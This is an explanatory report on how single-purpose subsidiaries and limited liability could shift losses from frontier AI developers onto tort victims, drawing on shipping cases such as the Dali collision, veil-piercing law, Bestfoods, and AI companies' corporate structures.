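# Limited liability and single-purpose companies for frontier AI models

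## What is a single-purpose company, and how does it limit its owners' losses?

A single-purpose company is a separate legal entity that its owners set up to hold one asset or run one project, such as an office building, a cargo ship or a power plant. The company owns the asset, borrows against it, signs contracts relating to it and owes any damages arising from it. If the company owes more than the asset is worth, it can go bankrupt while its owners keep their other assets. Property developers and shipowners have used the arrangement for decades, and their lenders often insist on it.

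A developer of artificial intelligence could use single-purpose companies too. It would place each frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) in its own company, so that a disaster involving one model would cost the developer no more than it had put into that company. Others would bear the rest of the loss, and it matters whether they agreed to the risk. When a mortgaged building burns down, that loss falls mainly on a bank that accepted the risk and charged for it, but when a ship knocks down a bridge, or criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, it falls on people who agreed to nothing.

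### Limited liability and two walls

Limited liability means that a company's owners can lose what they invested in it but do not owe its debts. Someone who buys $1,000 of shares in an airline can lose at most $1,000, even if the airline owes far more after a crash. When one company owns another, the owner is called the parent and the company it owns is called the subsidiary. Limited liability ordinarily protects a parent just as it protects a small shareholder, but protecting parents is harder to justify. Vuillemey (2020) notes in *Evading Corporate Responsibilities*, a study of the shipping industry, that the rule's usual benefits, such as letting investors spread their money over many firms, apply mainly to individuals.

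Some of a company's debts come from contracts, such as loans, wages and unpaid invoices. Others come from torts, which are civil wrongs for which the victim can claim damages. Most tort claims rest on negligence, which means that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and the failure caused the harm. For a few activities, the law imposes strict liability, which means that the defendant must pay for the harm however careful it was. The textbook example is blasting with explosives. Neither rule helps a victim much if the defendant is "judgment-proof", the legal term for a defendant that cannot pay the full damages a court awards. A person with no savings is judgment-proof, and a company can be deliberately set up to be so, with one asset and a large loan.

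When a company is a separate legal entity, its creditors cannot reach the owners' other property, and the owners' other creditors cannot easily reach what the company holds. If a parent goes bankrupt, its creditors can take its shares in the subsidiary, but a shareholder gets only what remains after the subsidiary has paid its own creditors. However, courts sometimes make owners pay a company's debts when the owners have abused its separate legal form (veil piercing), and bankruptcy judges occasionally pool the assets of a parent and its subsidiaries.

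### A building, a loan and a fire

Suppose a property group sets up a company to buy a $100 million building. The group puts in $30 million, and a bank lends the company the other $70 million, secured by a mortgage on the building. The loan is non-recourse, meaning that the bank can seek repayment only from the company and its building. The building then burns down. Assume for simplicity that it was uninsured and that the bare site is worth nothing.

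The group loses its $30 million and the bank loses its $70 million. If the group had bought the building in its own name with an ordinary loan, it would have lost the full $100 million, because it would still owe the bank.

The bank cannot lose more than it lent plus the interest due. It could also price the risk before lending. If the chance of such a fire is one in a thousand each year, the bank loses $70,000 a year on average, and an extra tenth of a percentage point of interest covers that. If it finds the risk too high, it can lend $50 million instead of $70 million, ask the parent for a guarantee, or refuse the loan. It can also require fire insurance, as real lenders nearly always do.

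Mortgage lenders also typically demand separateness covenants, which are promises that the company will keep its own books and bank account, sign contracts in its own name, pay its bills from its own money, run no other business, take on no other significant debt and guarantee no one else's debt. A company that keeps these promises will have few new creditors competing with the lender. The promises also make it harder for a court to treat the company and its parent as one if the parent fails.

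On larger loans, the lender usually wants the company to have an independent director too, often from a firm that specialises in providing them. The company needs this director's consent to file for bankruptcy. Lenders worry that a parent in trouble will put a healthy subsidiary into bankruptcy too, which would stop the bank from taking the building. An independent director has no job at the parent to protect and can vote no. The lender therefore requires and enforces much of the separateness that shields the owner.

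The fire could instead spread and do $300 million of damage to the buildings next door. If a court found the company negligent because it had let the sprinklers fail, the neighbours would become involuntary creditors of the company. It would owe them money because it had harmed them, even though they had never agreed to deal with it.

| Who bears the loss (illustrative, $ million) | Group owns the building directly | Single-purpose company owns it |
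|---|---|---|
| Property group | 400 | 30 |
| Bank | 0 | 70 |
| Neighbours | 0 | 300 |

Assuming that the group is rich enough to pay, the total loss is $400 million either way, and the company only moves $370 million of it onto other people. The bank took its share knowingly and for a fee. The neighbours set no interest rate, wrote no covenants and appointed no director, and their losses can exceed the value of the building. The bank may also be paid before them, because the mortgage gives it first claim on the proceeds from selling the site.

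Vuillemey draws the same contrast and expects tort victims to lose orders of magnitude more than lenders, because the victims cannot protect themselves by contract. A lender that foresees a large loss can lend less or charge more, but a neighbour who foresees one can do little except move house. This is an inference from theory, not a measurement, though it is hard to see what would have the opposite effect.

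### One ship, one company

Few industries use single-purpose companies as widely as shipping. Vuillemey looked at all 29,691 large merchant ships active on one day in September 2020 and found that 89.97% of their registered owners owned exactly one of these ships, counting each owner once regardless of fleet size. Among groups with at least ten ships, the median had about 81 registered owners for every 100 ships.

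People in shipping are fairly open about the reason. According to the ship-finance magazine Marine Money (2017), the traditional thinking was that after a catastrophe, the owners' exposure would be limited to the liability insurance available for that single ship and would not extend to the rest of the fleet.

The structure also weakens one of a maritime claimant's best tools. A claimant can ask a court to arrest a ship, which means holding it in port, and owners commonly post security to get it released. Treaties of 1952 and 1999 also let claimants arrest other ships of the same owner, but if each ship has its own company, no other ship has the same owner. Karimov (2024), in *Arrest of associated ships from a common law perspective*, reports that only South Africa has passed separate rules to let claimants arrest an associated ship.

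Lending could also explain many one-ship companies, because a bank that lends against a ship wants its collateral protected from the owner's other creditors. Vuillemey therefore tested whether groups use the structure more for riskier ships. Within the same shipping group in the same month, the ultimate owner was less likely to hold a ship directly if it was larger, older or single-hulled, all of which raise the likely cost or chance of a spill. Vuillemey also studied ships that port inspectors had detained for serious defects. In the three months after a detention, the chance that the ship changed its registered owner rose by 1.7 percentage points, while the chance that it changed its ultimate owner rose by 1.0 points. The gap suggests that some groups kept the ship but moved it into a different company once they knew it was risky.

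These effects are small, and a cautious lender might also ask for more separation around a tanker in poor condition. But the detention result is hard to explain by financing alone, and it is consistent with the shipping industry's own account.

### The 1851 Act and the Torrey Canyon

Shipowners in American courts can also limit their losses without forming a company. Under the Limitation of Liability Act of 1851, a vessel's owner can ask a federal court to cap what it owes for an accident at the vessel's value afterwards, plus any freight charges still due for the voyage. Both people and companies can seek the cap, however many ships they own. The Act covers only vessels, so an AI developer that copied the one-ship company would not get this cap.

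Because the court measures the ship's value after the accident, a worse wreck means a lower cap. The extreme case is the *Torrey Canyon*, a supertanker that ran aground off Cornwall on 18 March 1967 and spilled crude oil onto the coasts of England and France. British planes eventually bombed the wreck. The ship's owner, a Bermudian company called the Barracuda Tanker Corporation, had leased it on a long charter to the Union Oil Company of California. The Attorney-General told the House of Commons that both companies had gone to court in New York to limit their liability to 50 dollars, the value of a lifeboat, which was all that remained of the ship (Hansard, 1967).

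Britain got its security outside the American court. Barracuda also owned two sister tankers, the *Sansinena* and the *Lake Palourde*, and NZPA-Reuter's *Tankers Warned*, a newspaper report from that May, said Britain had threatened to arrest either of them if it entered British waters. By October, the Attorney-General told the Commons, Britain had obtained a £3 million bond in a suit against Barracuda in Singapore, about $8.4 million at the exchange rate of the day. If Barracuda had put each tanker in its own company, Britain would have had no sister ships to threaten. The disaster also led governments to write the first international rules on compensation for oil pollution (Rares 2017, *Ships that Changed the Law*).

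Claimants can also challenge the cap directly. An owner loses it if negligence or an unseaworthy ship caused the accident and the owner had "privity or knowledge" of the problem, which roughly means that it took part in the fault or knew of it. In *Exxon Shipping Company v. Cailleteau* (1989), a federal appeals court said that a court first asks which negligent acts or unseaworthy conditions caused the accident, and then whether the owner had privity or knowledge of those particular ones. Once claimants have proved the fault, the owner generally has to prove that it lacked privity or knowledge. If the owner is a company, the knowledge that matters is broadly that of its managers. The company therefore keeps the cap if the accident came from a helmsman's unforeseeable mistake, but loses it if the cause was a defect that head office had read about and ignored.

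### The Dali

Early on 26 March 2024, the *Dali*, a 984-foot container ship leaving Baltimore, lost power and hit a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed and six construction workers died. One Singapore company, Grace Ocean, owned the ship, and another, Synergy Marine, managed it.

Six days later both companies asked a federal court in Maryland to apply the 1851 Act. Grace Ocean and Synergy Marine's *Motion to Accept Interim Stipulation for Value and Stipulation for Costs* (2024) offered security of $43,671,000, including $1,000 for court costs. The companies reached this sum by valuing the ship at up to $90 million, subtracting $28 million for repairs and about $19.5 million for salvage, and adding $1.1 million of freight, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Owner, Manager of Ship that Crashed into Baltimore Bridge* (2024). They also asked the judge to halt all other lawsuits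 against them over the accident, so that anyone with a claim would have to bring it to that court.

The company form seems to have mattered less here than the Act. FreightWaves' *5 things to know about cargo ship that brought down Baltimore bridge* put Grace Ocean's fleet at 50 ships, and the US government named Grace Ocean as the *Dali*'s sole owner. So the owner was apparently not a one-ship company, and it would have had other ships to lose if claimants had defeated the cap.

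Synergy's position was weaker because the Act protects owners and Synergy was a manager. Maryland asked the court to dismiss Synergy's request. Judge James Bredar refused in January 2026, finding that the facts were mixed on whether Synergy could count as an owner (Insurance Journal, 2026).

The dispute over what the owner knew was going to be about maintenance. The US Department of Justice's *United States' Claim and Answer* (2024) alleged that heavy vibration had long been shaking the transformer that failed, and that someone had wedged a metal cargo hook against it as a makeshift brace. It also alleged that the ship was supplying its generators with fuel through a pump meant for flushing fuel lines, which could not restart by itself after a blackout. The most damaging allegation for the cap was that a former captain had written that the vibrations had been reported to Synergy. Federal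 accident investigators later traced the first blackout to a single loose signal wire. An owner could plausibly say it knew nothing about one wire, but it would be harder to say that about the vibration if the reports had reached the people running the ship.

No court has decided between these accounts. Bredar had set aside sixteen days from 1 June 2026 for a trial on the cap alone, but the big claimants settled first. Maryland's share was $2.25 billion, more than fifty times the cap (Maryland Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators*, 2026). The federal government settled for about $100 million, and the bereaved families settled on undisclosed terms. Bredar postponed the trial indefinitely on the day it was due to open.

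A payment that size suggests that the companies and their insurers did not want to rely heavily on the 1851 Act, though they were also paying to avoid a public trial and a demand for punitive damages. The settlement covers roughly half the cost of a new bridge, which Maryland officials put at $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion, according to the ABA Journal. The Attorney General's office said that it had examined the companies' resources, including their insurance limits, and concluded that it could not get more from them. The payment was therefore probably limited by the money available, much of which depended on how much insurance the ship carried.

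Other claimants recovered nothing, for a reason unrelated to either shield. On 25 August 2026 Bredar dismissed most of the remaining claims under a 1927 Supreme Court decision, *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint*, which bars recovery for purely economic losses unless the claimant had a property interest in what was damaged. The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims* lists longshoremen who lost work, a sugar refiner and a yacht sales company among those whose claims were dismissed. *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the surviving claims were Baltimore's for a broken water main, the county's for its waterways and shorelines, and four for cargo.

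At that point no court had yet ruled on whether the Act protects either company, and a ruling may be a long way off. Federal prosecutors have charged Synergy and one of its superintendents with crimes connected to the ship's operation, and WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse* gives October 2027 as the trial date. The Maritime Executive's *Dali Civil Trial Delayed to Consider Legal Issue After Most Claims Settle* (2026) reports that lawyers for the city and county have argued that a conviction would rule out the cap for both companies.

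## What would a company holding one frontier model own and owe?

A company set up to hold one AI model might own almost nothing that its creditors could sell, whereas a company that owns a tanker has a ship they can seize and sell. How much the AI company owns would depend on how the developer divides the work between itself and the new company. The developer would settle most of that division in contracts between the two companies, which the same people control.

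Suppose that a developer, the parent, wants to launch its next model through a subsidiary that does nothing else.

### Training and the weights

The parent would almost certainly train the model, because it already has the researchers, the data and the code. It would then hold the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and would have to give the subsidiary some right to use them.

The parent could transfer ownership of the weights to the subsidiary, whose creditors could then ask a court to sell them, along with any copyright or trade-secret rights in them. Or the parent could keep ownership and grant the subsidiary a licence. American courts generally do not let a bankrupt company's trustee transfer a non-exclusive patent or copyright licence without the owner's consent, so the creditors would probably have nothing to sell unless the parent agreed. A parent that cared mainly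 about limiting its liability would therefore choose a licence.

The parent keeps the training data, the code and the earlier models, so the subsidiary's creditors cannot claim them. But the parent also decided what the model learned and how thoroughly to test it. If careless training caused the harm, victims could sue the parent for its own negligence, and the subsidiary's separate legal status would be no defence.

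### Customers, staff and computers

The subsidiary would sign the contracts with customers, including deployers, which are businesses that use the model in their own products or operations. Its creditors could collect any unpaid bills. The contracts would probably cap what the subsidiary owes a customer, but the cap would not bind a hospital that criminals used the model to attack. The arrangement would also be a nuisance to run, because customers would have to sign with a new company for each new model, and a large customer might want the parent's guarantee first.

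Either company could employ the safety staff. If the parent employs them and lends them to the subsidiary for a fee, the subsidiary pays another bill and its creditors gain nothing. If the subsidiary employs them, the creditors still cannot sell anyone's labour, but the subsidiary has its own people to test the model, watch for misuse and switch it off. A judge would also be more likely to see the subsidiary as a real business. Safety researchers are scarce and tend to work on several models, so the parent would probably keep them, and its own employees would then be making the decisions that victims later complain about.

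Throughout the design, keeping more in the parent leaves less for the subsidiary's creditors to reach, but it also means the parent does more that victims could sue it for directly.

The subsidiary would rent its computers from the parent or a cloud provider, so creditors could not sell the machines, though they might recover some prepaid rent. The rent can be very high. Anthropic's computing contract with SpaceX is worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). At that rate, $200 million would last less than five days, although one model would presumably need only part of that capacity.

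A landlord is unlikely to rely on such a tenant alone. SpaceX leases some of its AI hardware through deals with the investment firm Valor. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guaranteed the payments, which came to $885 million in 2025 and $857 million in the first two months of 2026, according to a news report on SpaceX's filing republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. A mortgage lender might require a similar guarantee.

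### Insurance, royalties and dividends

The subsidiary could buy its own liability insurance, or the parent could add it to a group policy. Insurance may be the most useful asset for victims, because it does not lose its value in the disaster and the landlord generally has no claim on it. But a group policy often has one limit for all the companies it covers, so claims over another model could use it up. Some policies also pay defence lawyers out of the same limit. Many technology policies cover only claims made while the policy is running, so there may be no cover for a victim who discovers the harm after the model is retired, unless the company paid for an extension.

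The parent can take money out of the subsidiary as dividends or royalties. Company law generally forbids dividends, which are a share of profits, if paying them would leave the company insolvent. But the subsidiary owes royalties for the licence whether or not it makes a profit. Suppose the model brings in $3 billion a year and computing costs $1 billion. If royalties and staff fees take another $1.9 billion, only $100 million a year builds up where creditors can reach it. If the subsidiary still owed royalties on the day of the disaster, the parent would be a creditor too, with a claim on the remaining cash alongside the victims unless a court ranked it behind them.

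Lenders protect themselves against this sort of drain. SpaceX's credit agreements restrict the dividends it can pay its shareholders, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors ahead of its stock market listing. A subsidiary's lenders could demand the same restriction and extend it to royalties.

### A $20 billion judgment

Suppose, for illustration, that the parent did transfer the weights, which cost $2 billion to train. The subsidiary also has $200 million in cash and $300 million of liability insurance, and the parent group is worth $500 billion. Criminals use the model to attack hospitals. A court finds that the subsidiary negligently ignored warnings and awards the victims $20 billion. After that, nobody will pay anything for the weights. The subsidiary has no other creditors, and its insurer pays the full $300 million.

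The victims recover $500 million from the cash and the insurance, which is 2.5% of what the court awarded them. The owner loses the weights and the cash, together worth $2.2 billion, or 0.44% of the group's value.

| Who bears the loss (illustrative, $ billion) | Parent holds the model directly | Subsidiary holds the model |
|---|---|---|
| Parent group | 21.7 | 2.2 |
| Insurer | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Victims | 0 | 19.5 |

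The subsidiary moves $19.5 billion of the loss onto the victims, although the group could have covered that sum with about 4% of its value.

The victims' share depends heavily on what the weights are worth afterwards. If a buyer paid the full $2 billion for them, the victims would recover $2.5 billion, or 12.5%. If the company only licensed the weights, the victims would get none of that $2 billion, because the weights would belong to the parent.

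How much the victims recover also depends on how the parent put in the cash. If the parent had lent the subsidiary the $200 million, secured on everything the subsidiary owned, instead of investing it in shares, the parent would have first claim on the cash. The victims would then have only the insurance, which would cover 1.5% of the judgment. A court might refuse to treat such a loan as genuine, especially if the subsidiary had almost no capital of its own.

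The parent's loss is probably less than $2.2 billion. It spent the $2 billion on training before the launch, so the disaster deprives it only of future income. If the model was going to earn back its training cost evenly over eighteen months and the disaster came after twelve, the parent would lose only about $670 million of that income. The subsidiary's actual accounts might not value the weights at $2 billion either, since American accounting rules treat most research spending as an expense rather than an asset.

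### Where a model is unlike a ship

A creditor who arrests a ship takes it away from its owner, but seizing a copy of a model's weights may not do the same, because other copies may sit on servers in several countries, some of them the parent's. A buyer would be paying for exclusive use, so creditors would need a court to stop everyone else from using the weights. If the developer had published them, there would be no exclusivity left to sell. A sale could also be dangerous. If a model had just helped criminals shut down hospitals, the highest bidder might want it for that reason, and a judge or a government might well forbid the auction.

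Unlike a shipowner, who has to replace a lost ship at full price, a developer that loses a model still has the data, code and staff that produced it, and probably has a newer model in training. All of these are in the parent company, where the old subsidiary's creditors can't reach them. The developer would put the newer model in a new company, which would have no debts unless a court held it responsible for the old company's debts under the rules on successor liability.

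Merchant ships commonly trade for twenty years or more, but a developer may retire a frontier model within a year or two. A model's company would have little time to build up reserves, and it might have closed before some victims knew they had a claim, though special rules govern claims against dissolved companies. There could also be many of these companies. To explain one slow quarter at Anthropic, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed complaints about three versions of its Opus model, 4.7, 4.8 and 5 (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). One company per model would have meant three companies for those versions alone.

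That assumes each version counts as a separate model. Models are harder to tell apart than ships, because a developer may sell large and small versions of a model, adapt it for particular customers and update it between releases. If an update caused the harm, the victims and the parent could disagree about which company had been running the updated model.

### SpaceX and xAI

The closest real arrangement is a subsidiary that holds a developer's whole AI business. For example, in February 2026 the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI, which made the Grok chatbot and owned the social network X. Elon Musk controlled both companies.

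SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) set out a two-step purchase of xAI, using two Nevada companies SpaceX had formed for the deal. The first merged into xAI's holding company, making it a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX. The holding company then merged into the second, a limited liability company, which took the name X.AI Holdings LLC. xAI's shareholders exchanged their shares for SpaceX shares, though some staff could take cash instead. SpaceX never merged with xAI, so the deal did not by itself make SpaceX liable for xAI's debts.

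There may be a second liability barrier lower in the corporate structure. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) concluded from Nevada filings and press reports that xAI's holding company probably already owned separate operating companies for xAI and for X.

The merger agreement shows that SpaceX bought xAI as a subsidiary. Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* reported that this structure kept xAI's debts, legal liabilities and contracts separate from SpaceX's, and helped to insulate SpaceX from investigations, including a European one into sexualised images of real women that Grok had allegedly spread. Reuters relied partly on unnamed people who knew the deal.

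Liability was only one reason for this structure, which also let xAI's shareholders defer tax and avoided early repayment of xAI's bonds. That mattered because xAI had inherited $12 billion of debt from X, and the combined company had since borrowed at least $5 billion more. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer, told Reuters that in such a purchase "no prior liabilities of the target necessarily become liabilities of the parent". Simon was talking about liabilities that existed before the purchase. SpaceX has a weaker argument against liability for harm Grok does later if SpaceX's own managers are running Grok.

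Bond investors seem to have expected SpaceX to support xAI anyway. Reuters reported that one set of xAI's bonds rose from 107 cents on the dollar before the merger to 113.5 cents just after it, and attributed the rise to SpaceX's stronger finances. That expectation is reasonable even with limited liability in place, because a parent that wants to keep borrowing has a good reason to make sure its subsidiary's lenders are paid. It has less reason to pay the subsidiary's tort victims, because it doesn't depend on them for future loans.

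How much xAI could pay depends heavily on SpaceX's support. The group's AI segment made an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 and spent $12.7 billion on capital investment, so it needed a lot of money beyond its own profits. At the end of March 2026 the whole group had assets of $102 billion and liabilities of $60.5 billion, according to SpaceX. These are consolidated figures, which treat the parent and its subsidiaries as one company, so someone suing xAI could not tell from them how much of the $102 billion belongs to xAI.

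The merger did increase one kind of exposure for the parent. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog about directors' and officers' liability, argued that the merger made xAI's legal and regulatory risks part of what SpaceX's board must oversee. But a claim that directors neglected that duty normally belongs to the company or its shareholders, so the people whom Grok harmed could not bring it.

It is unclear whether the separate company still exists or, if it does, how long it will last. On 6 May 2026 Musk wrote that "xAI will be dissolved as a separate company" and would become SpaceXAI (Bernama, 2026, *Musk Says xAI to No Longer Operate as Separate Company*). The new name became official in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*), but a company can change its name without moving any assets or debts. In August, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI,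 privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) still described patent disputes involving SpaceX's "xAI subsidiary".

The difference matters to anyone with a claim. If SpaceX merged the subsidiary into itself, it would take on the subsidiary's debts, but if it only changed the name, limited liability would still shield SpaceX from those debts. MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026) reports the amount SpaceX set aside that summer. The figure does not show which of these happened, because a parent's consolidated accounts would include its subsidiaries' expected losses either way.

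### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic has a simpler structure. Anthropic, PBC, which offered shares to the public in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is a Delaware public benefit corporation and must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The same company contracts directly with at least some customers, including schools. Its *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* cover access to its models through software, along with other products, in one agreement. The market research firm PitchBook (2026) also described Anthropic as a single corporate entity, though before the filing came out.

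The unusual parts of Anthropic's structure concern votes. The founders' company gets a single share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust can choose most of the board. Neither arrangement puts a model's assets or debts in a separate company, so someone with a judgment against Anthropic, PBC over one Claude model could seek payment from anything Anthropic, PBC owns. Mowshowitz put its money on hand in October 2026 at about $131 billion, roughly 650 times the cash in the illustrative subsidiary. If Anthropic failed, however, people with such judgments would compete for payment with its computing suppliers, to which it had committed roughly $800 billion.

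PitchBook contrasted OpenAI's "multi-entity restructure" with Anthropic's single company. Since October 2025 a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a for-profit public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. Google, whose DeepMind unit develops the Gemini models, is itself a subsidiary of the listed company Alphabet. In principle these layers could protect the foundation or Alphabet from the debts of the companies below them. The layers separate a nonprofit from a business, or Google from Alphabet's other ventures, but they don't separate one model from another.

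No developer is publicly known to use a separate company for each model. The practice is hard to rule out, because American securities rules let listed companies omit minor subsidiaries from the lists they publish. But a company that sold a flagship model would be hard to hide, since its name would appear in customers' contracts. Developers may have seen little reason to separate their models this way. The models share staff, hardware and customer accounts, which developers would have to divide again at every launch.

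## When could victims still reach the parent company?

The hospital victims in the illustration collected only $500 million of their $20 billion because only the subsidiary owed them the money. To reach the parent group's $500 billion, their lawyers could ask a court to make the parent pay the subsidiary's debt, or they could sue the parent for its own conduct. The second approach looks much more promising against a parent that trained the model.

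### Veil piercing

American courts decide whether to pierce the veil under state law, usually the law of the state where the company was formed. The wording of the test varies, but most courts ask whether the owner controlled the company so completely that the two had no real separate existence, and whether keeping them separate would allow a fraud or similar injustice. Judges typically look at whether the company had enough capital for its business, kept its own records, mixed its money with the owner's, or paid out money it needed to pay its creditors. Millon's *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability* calls these factors an "unweighted laundry list".

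An unpaid judgment does not normally count as the injustice, because then anyone with a claim against an insolvent company would qualify. Delaware courts are stricter than most and look for fraud or something like it in the use of the company form itself. Setting up a subsidiary to limit future losses is lawful, so a memo stating that purpose would not be enough.

A well-advised developer would keep separate books and hold proper board meetings for its single-purpose company, much as mortgage lenders require of a company that owns a single building. Victims would have a stronger argument that the company had too little capital, for example if it had $500 million in cash and insurance and faced a $20 billion judgment. However, courts generally judge capital by what the company could reasonably have expected to need when it started, and they seldom pierce the veil for thin capital alone.

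The best-known example is *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, which New York's highest court decided in 1966. A taxi injured John Walkovszky. Its owner, a company with two cabs, carried only the $10,000 of insurance the law required. William Carlton was a shareholder in ten such companies. The court refused to hold Carlton personally liable on those facts and said that if the required insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it. It left Walkovszky free to argue that Carlton had been running the business as his own.

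A developer with one company per model would resemble Carlton in most respects. But no American law sets a minimum amount of insurance for a frontier model, so the developer could not say that it had bought as much insurance as lawmakers thought sufficient. California's courts may also be more sympathetic to victims. In *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), after a girl drowned in a public swimming pool, the state's supreme court said that owners could be liable if they gave a company inadequate capital and took an active part in running it. However, that company had no substantial assets, and later California decisions have usually treated inadequate capital as only one factor in deciding whether owners are liable.

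Courts pierced the veil in 40% of the roughly 1,600 American decisions in Robert Thompson's 1991 study, and did so less often for tort claims (31%) than for contract claims (42%). One might expect the reverse, since tort victims never chose to deal with the company. *Veil-Piercing* (Oh 2010), which covered 2,908 decisions, found that tort claims succeeded more often than contract claims. It also found that claims involving fraud succeeded most often and that individual shareholders were at greater risk than corporate groups. A 2009 study by John Matheson, which looked only at parents and subsidiaries, found a success rate of about one in five.

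These figures cover only disputes that ended in a written decision, after some claimants had given up and others had settled, so they don't show a given victim's chance of success. Still, the lower rate for corporate groups is a bad sign for anyone suing a parent company over an AI model.

In a 2014 study, Jonathan Macey and Joshua Mitts argued that judges pierce the veil for just three reasons: to achieve the goals of a statute, to prevent fraud or misrepresentation by shareholders, or to advance the aims of bankruptcy law. These reasons did not include thin capital or neglected formalities. In 2026 Douglas Barnard and Peter Oh used language models to test this account of what drives the decisions.

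Barnard and Oh classified 1,000 opinions by hand, tested how well several computer models matched their classifications, and used the best one to predict the outcomes of another 16,202 opinions. They report in *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that capital and formalities do matter. However, interactions among words and phrases mattered more than all the traditional factors, which suggests that a factor's weight depends on which others are present. That fits *Walkovszky*, where there was little besides thin capital. Courts would be more likely to reach the parent of an AI model subsidiary if the subsidiary had little capital, paid most of its income to the parent and had no staff of its own. The method can only analyse the reasons judges wrote down.

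### Bestfoods

The leading American decision on a parent's liability for its own acts is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). It concerned a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, where investigators had found thousands of leaking drums of waste. Ott Chemical, a subsidiary of CPC International (later renamed Bestfoods), owned the plant from 1965 to 1972. Ott no longer existed by the time the federal government sued over the cost of the clean-up. The government relied on the Superfund law, which makes anyone who "operated" a polluting site liable.

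The Supreme Court held unanimously that CPC would owe Ott's share only if a court could pierce the veil, but that CPC would be liable in its own right if it had operated the plant. Owning Ott and filling its board with CPC executives was not enough. CPC's people had to have managed or directed work at the plant that related specifically to pollution, such as waste disposal or decisions about complying with environmental rules. Checking a subsidiary's results, approving its budget and setting general policies are all normal for an owner and do not count. (Economists have since used the ruling to study whether such protection makes parents less careful.)

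The court also had to decide which company an executive is acting for when both employ them. Judges presume that such an executive is acting for the subsidiary when handling its business. The presumption weakens if the act plainly hurts the subsidiary and helps the parent. Someone employed only by the parent is acting for the parent.

G.R.D. Williams, CPC's environmental affairs director, was such a person, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for a closer look at his role. The trial court then ruled for CPC. Williams had never visited the plant, and Ott had not followed his advice to delay spending on pollution control, according to *U.S. v. Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003). The paper contrasts this with Kayser-Roth Corporation, which a court held liable largely because an officer with no post at its subsidiary had decided to use the contaminant and had played a central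 part in environmental decisions.

The Supreme Court passage most relevant to a single-model subsidiary may be a footnote quoting a legal scholar's example. In the example, a parent observes every formality and gives its subsidiary adequate capital, but supervises the disposal of hazardous waste every day. The scholar argued that this parent should be liable even though no court could pierce the veil. A developer whose own staff test the model, monitor its misuse and decide whether to switch it off would be in much the same position.

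Owning and operating are also harder to separate when a company has only one asset. In the 1980s a federal appeals court held Donald LeoGrande personally liable under Superfund because he ran Shore Realty, a company created only to buy a contaminated property. Hopkins (1999), in *United States v. Bestfoods*, notes that the court gave two inconsistent reasons, that he managed the company and that he was in charge of the site. The inconsistency didn't affect the result, because the company apparently did nothing except manage the site. Similarly, if a subsidiary does nothing but deploy one model, a parent that makes its daily decisions is probably running the model too.

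### Negligence by the parent

*Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution statute, so people suing over an AI model would usually need a similar rule in ordinary tort law. Many states have one. The Illinois Supreme Court adopted such a rule in *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007), after two mechanics died in a refinery fire. Their families said the parent had forced the refinery into a "survival mode" budget, knowing that the cuts would have to come from safety, maintenance and training. The court held that a parent can be liable if it specifically directs an activity and could foresee the injury. Bad budgeting alone isn't enough, but the families had enough evidence to go to trial. The opinion also describes decisions in Texas and California that refused to hold parents liable for controlling a subsidiary's budget.

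The rule protected a parent company in 2024, when a federal appeals court applied it to the death of Derek Mesenbring, a fumigation worker who had inhaled methyl bromide. According to the opinion (*Mesenbring v. Rollins, Inc*, FindLaw), the parent set revenue targets and leased the building. But the subsidiary had its own safety department, methyl bromide specialist and training, and the parent did not direct how the subsidiary used the gas. A developer that wanted the same protection would have to give each model's company its own safety staff and let them make the decisions.

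Even then, the parent would have trained the model. A developer could cite *Bestfoods* to argue that it had only designed something that another company operated. In that case, CPC had developed some of the chemicals that Ott produced and had given Ott detailed specifications, and one CPC employee had advised on pressures and temperatures. The trial court found that this was ordinary custom manufacturing, because Ott's managers authorised the production and Ott's workers ran it.

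But the comparison is weak, because CPC's alleged wrong was the pollution at the plant, whereas a model's dangerous abilities come largely from its training. If the parent carelessly trained a model to help with attacks, or released it after inadequate tests, the victims would be complaining about the parent's own work and could sue it much as they might sue the designer of a faulty machine that another company sold. If the tests were sound and the subsidiary later switched off a misuse filter, the parent would have a much better defence.

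The decision to release the model might fall between the two. Suppose the same person runs both companies and, because a rival is about to release a better model, approves a launch that the subsidiary's safety staff oppose. The launch may help the parent's share price while exposing the subsidiary to ruin. A court could well conclude that this person was acting for the parent.

Victims who got this far would still have to show that the parent owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused their losses. The duty can be difficult to prove when criminals did the immediate harm. But victims who won could collect the full $20 billion from the parent.

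### The UK's approach

English courts very rarely pierce the veil. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), the Court of Appeal accepted that a group may organise itself so that future liabilities fall on one subsidiary. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), the Supreme Court suggested that piercing was mainly for people who use a company to evade an obligation they already have. A parent whose model company existed before the harm would not fit that description. But English courts have been fairly open to claims against parents for their own negligence.

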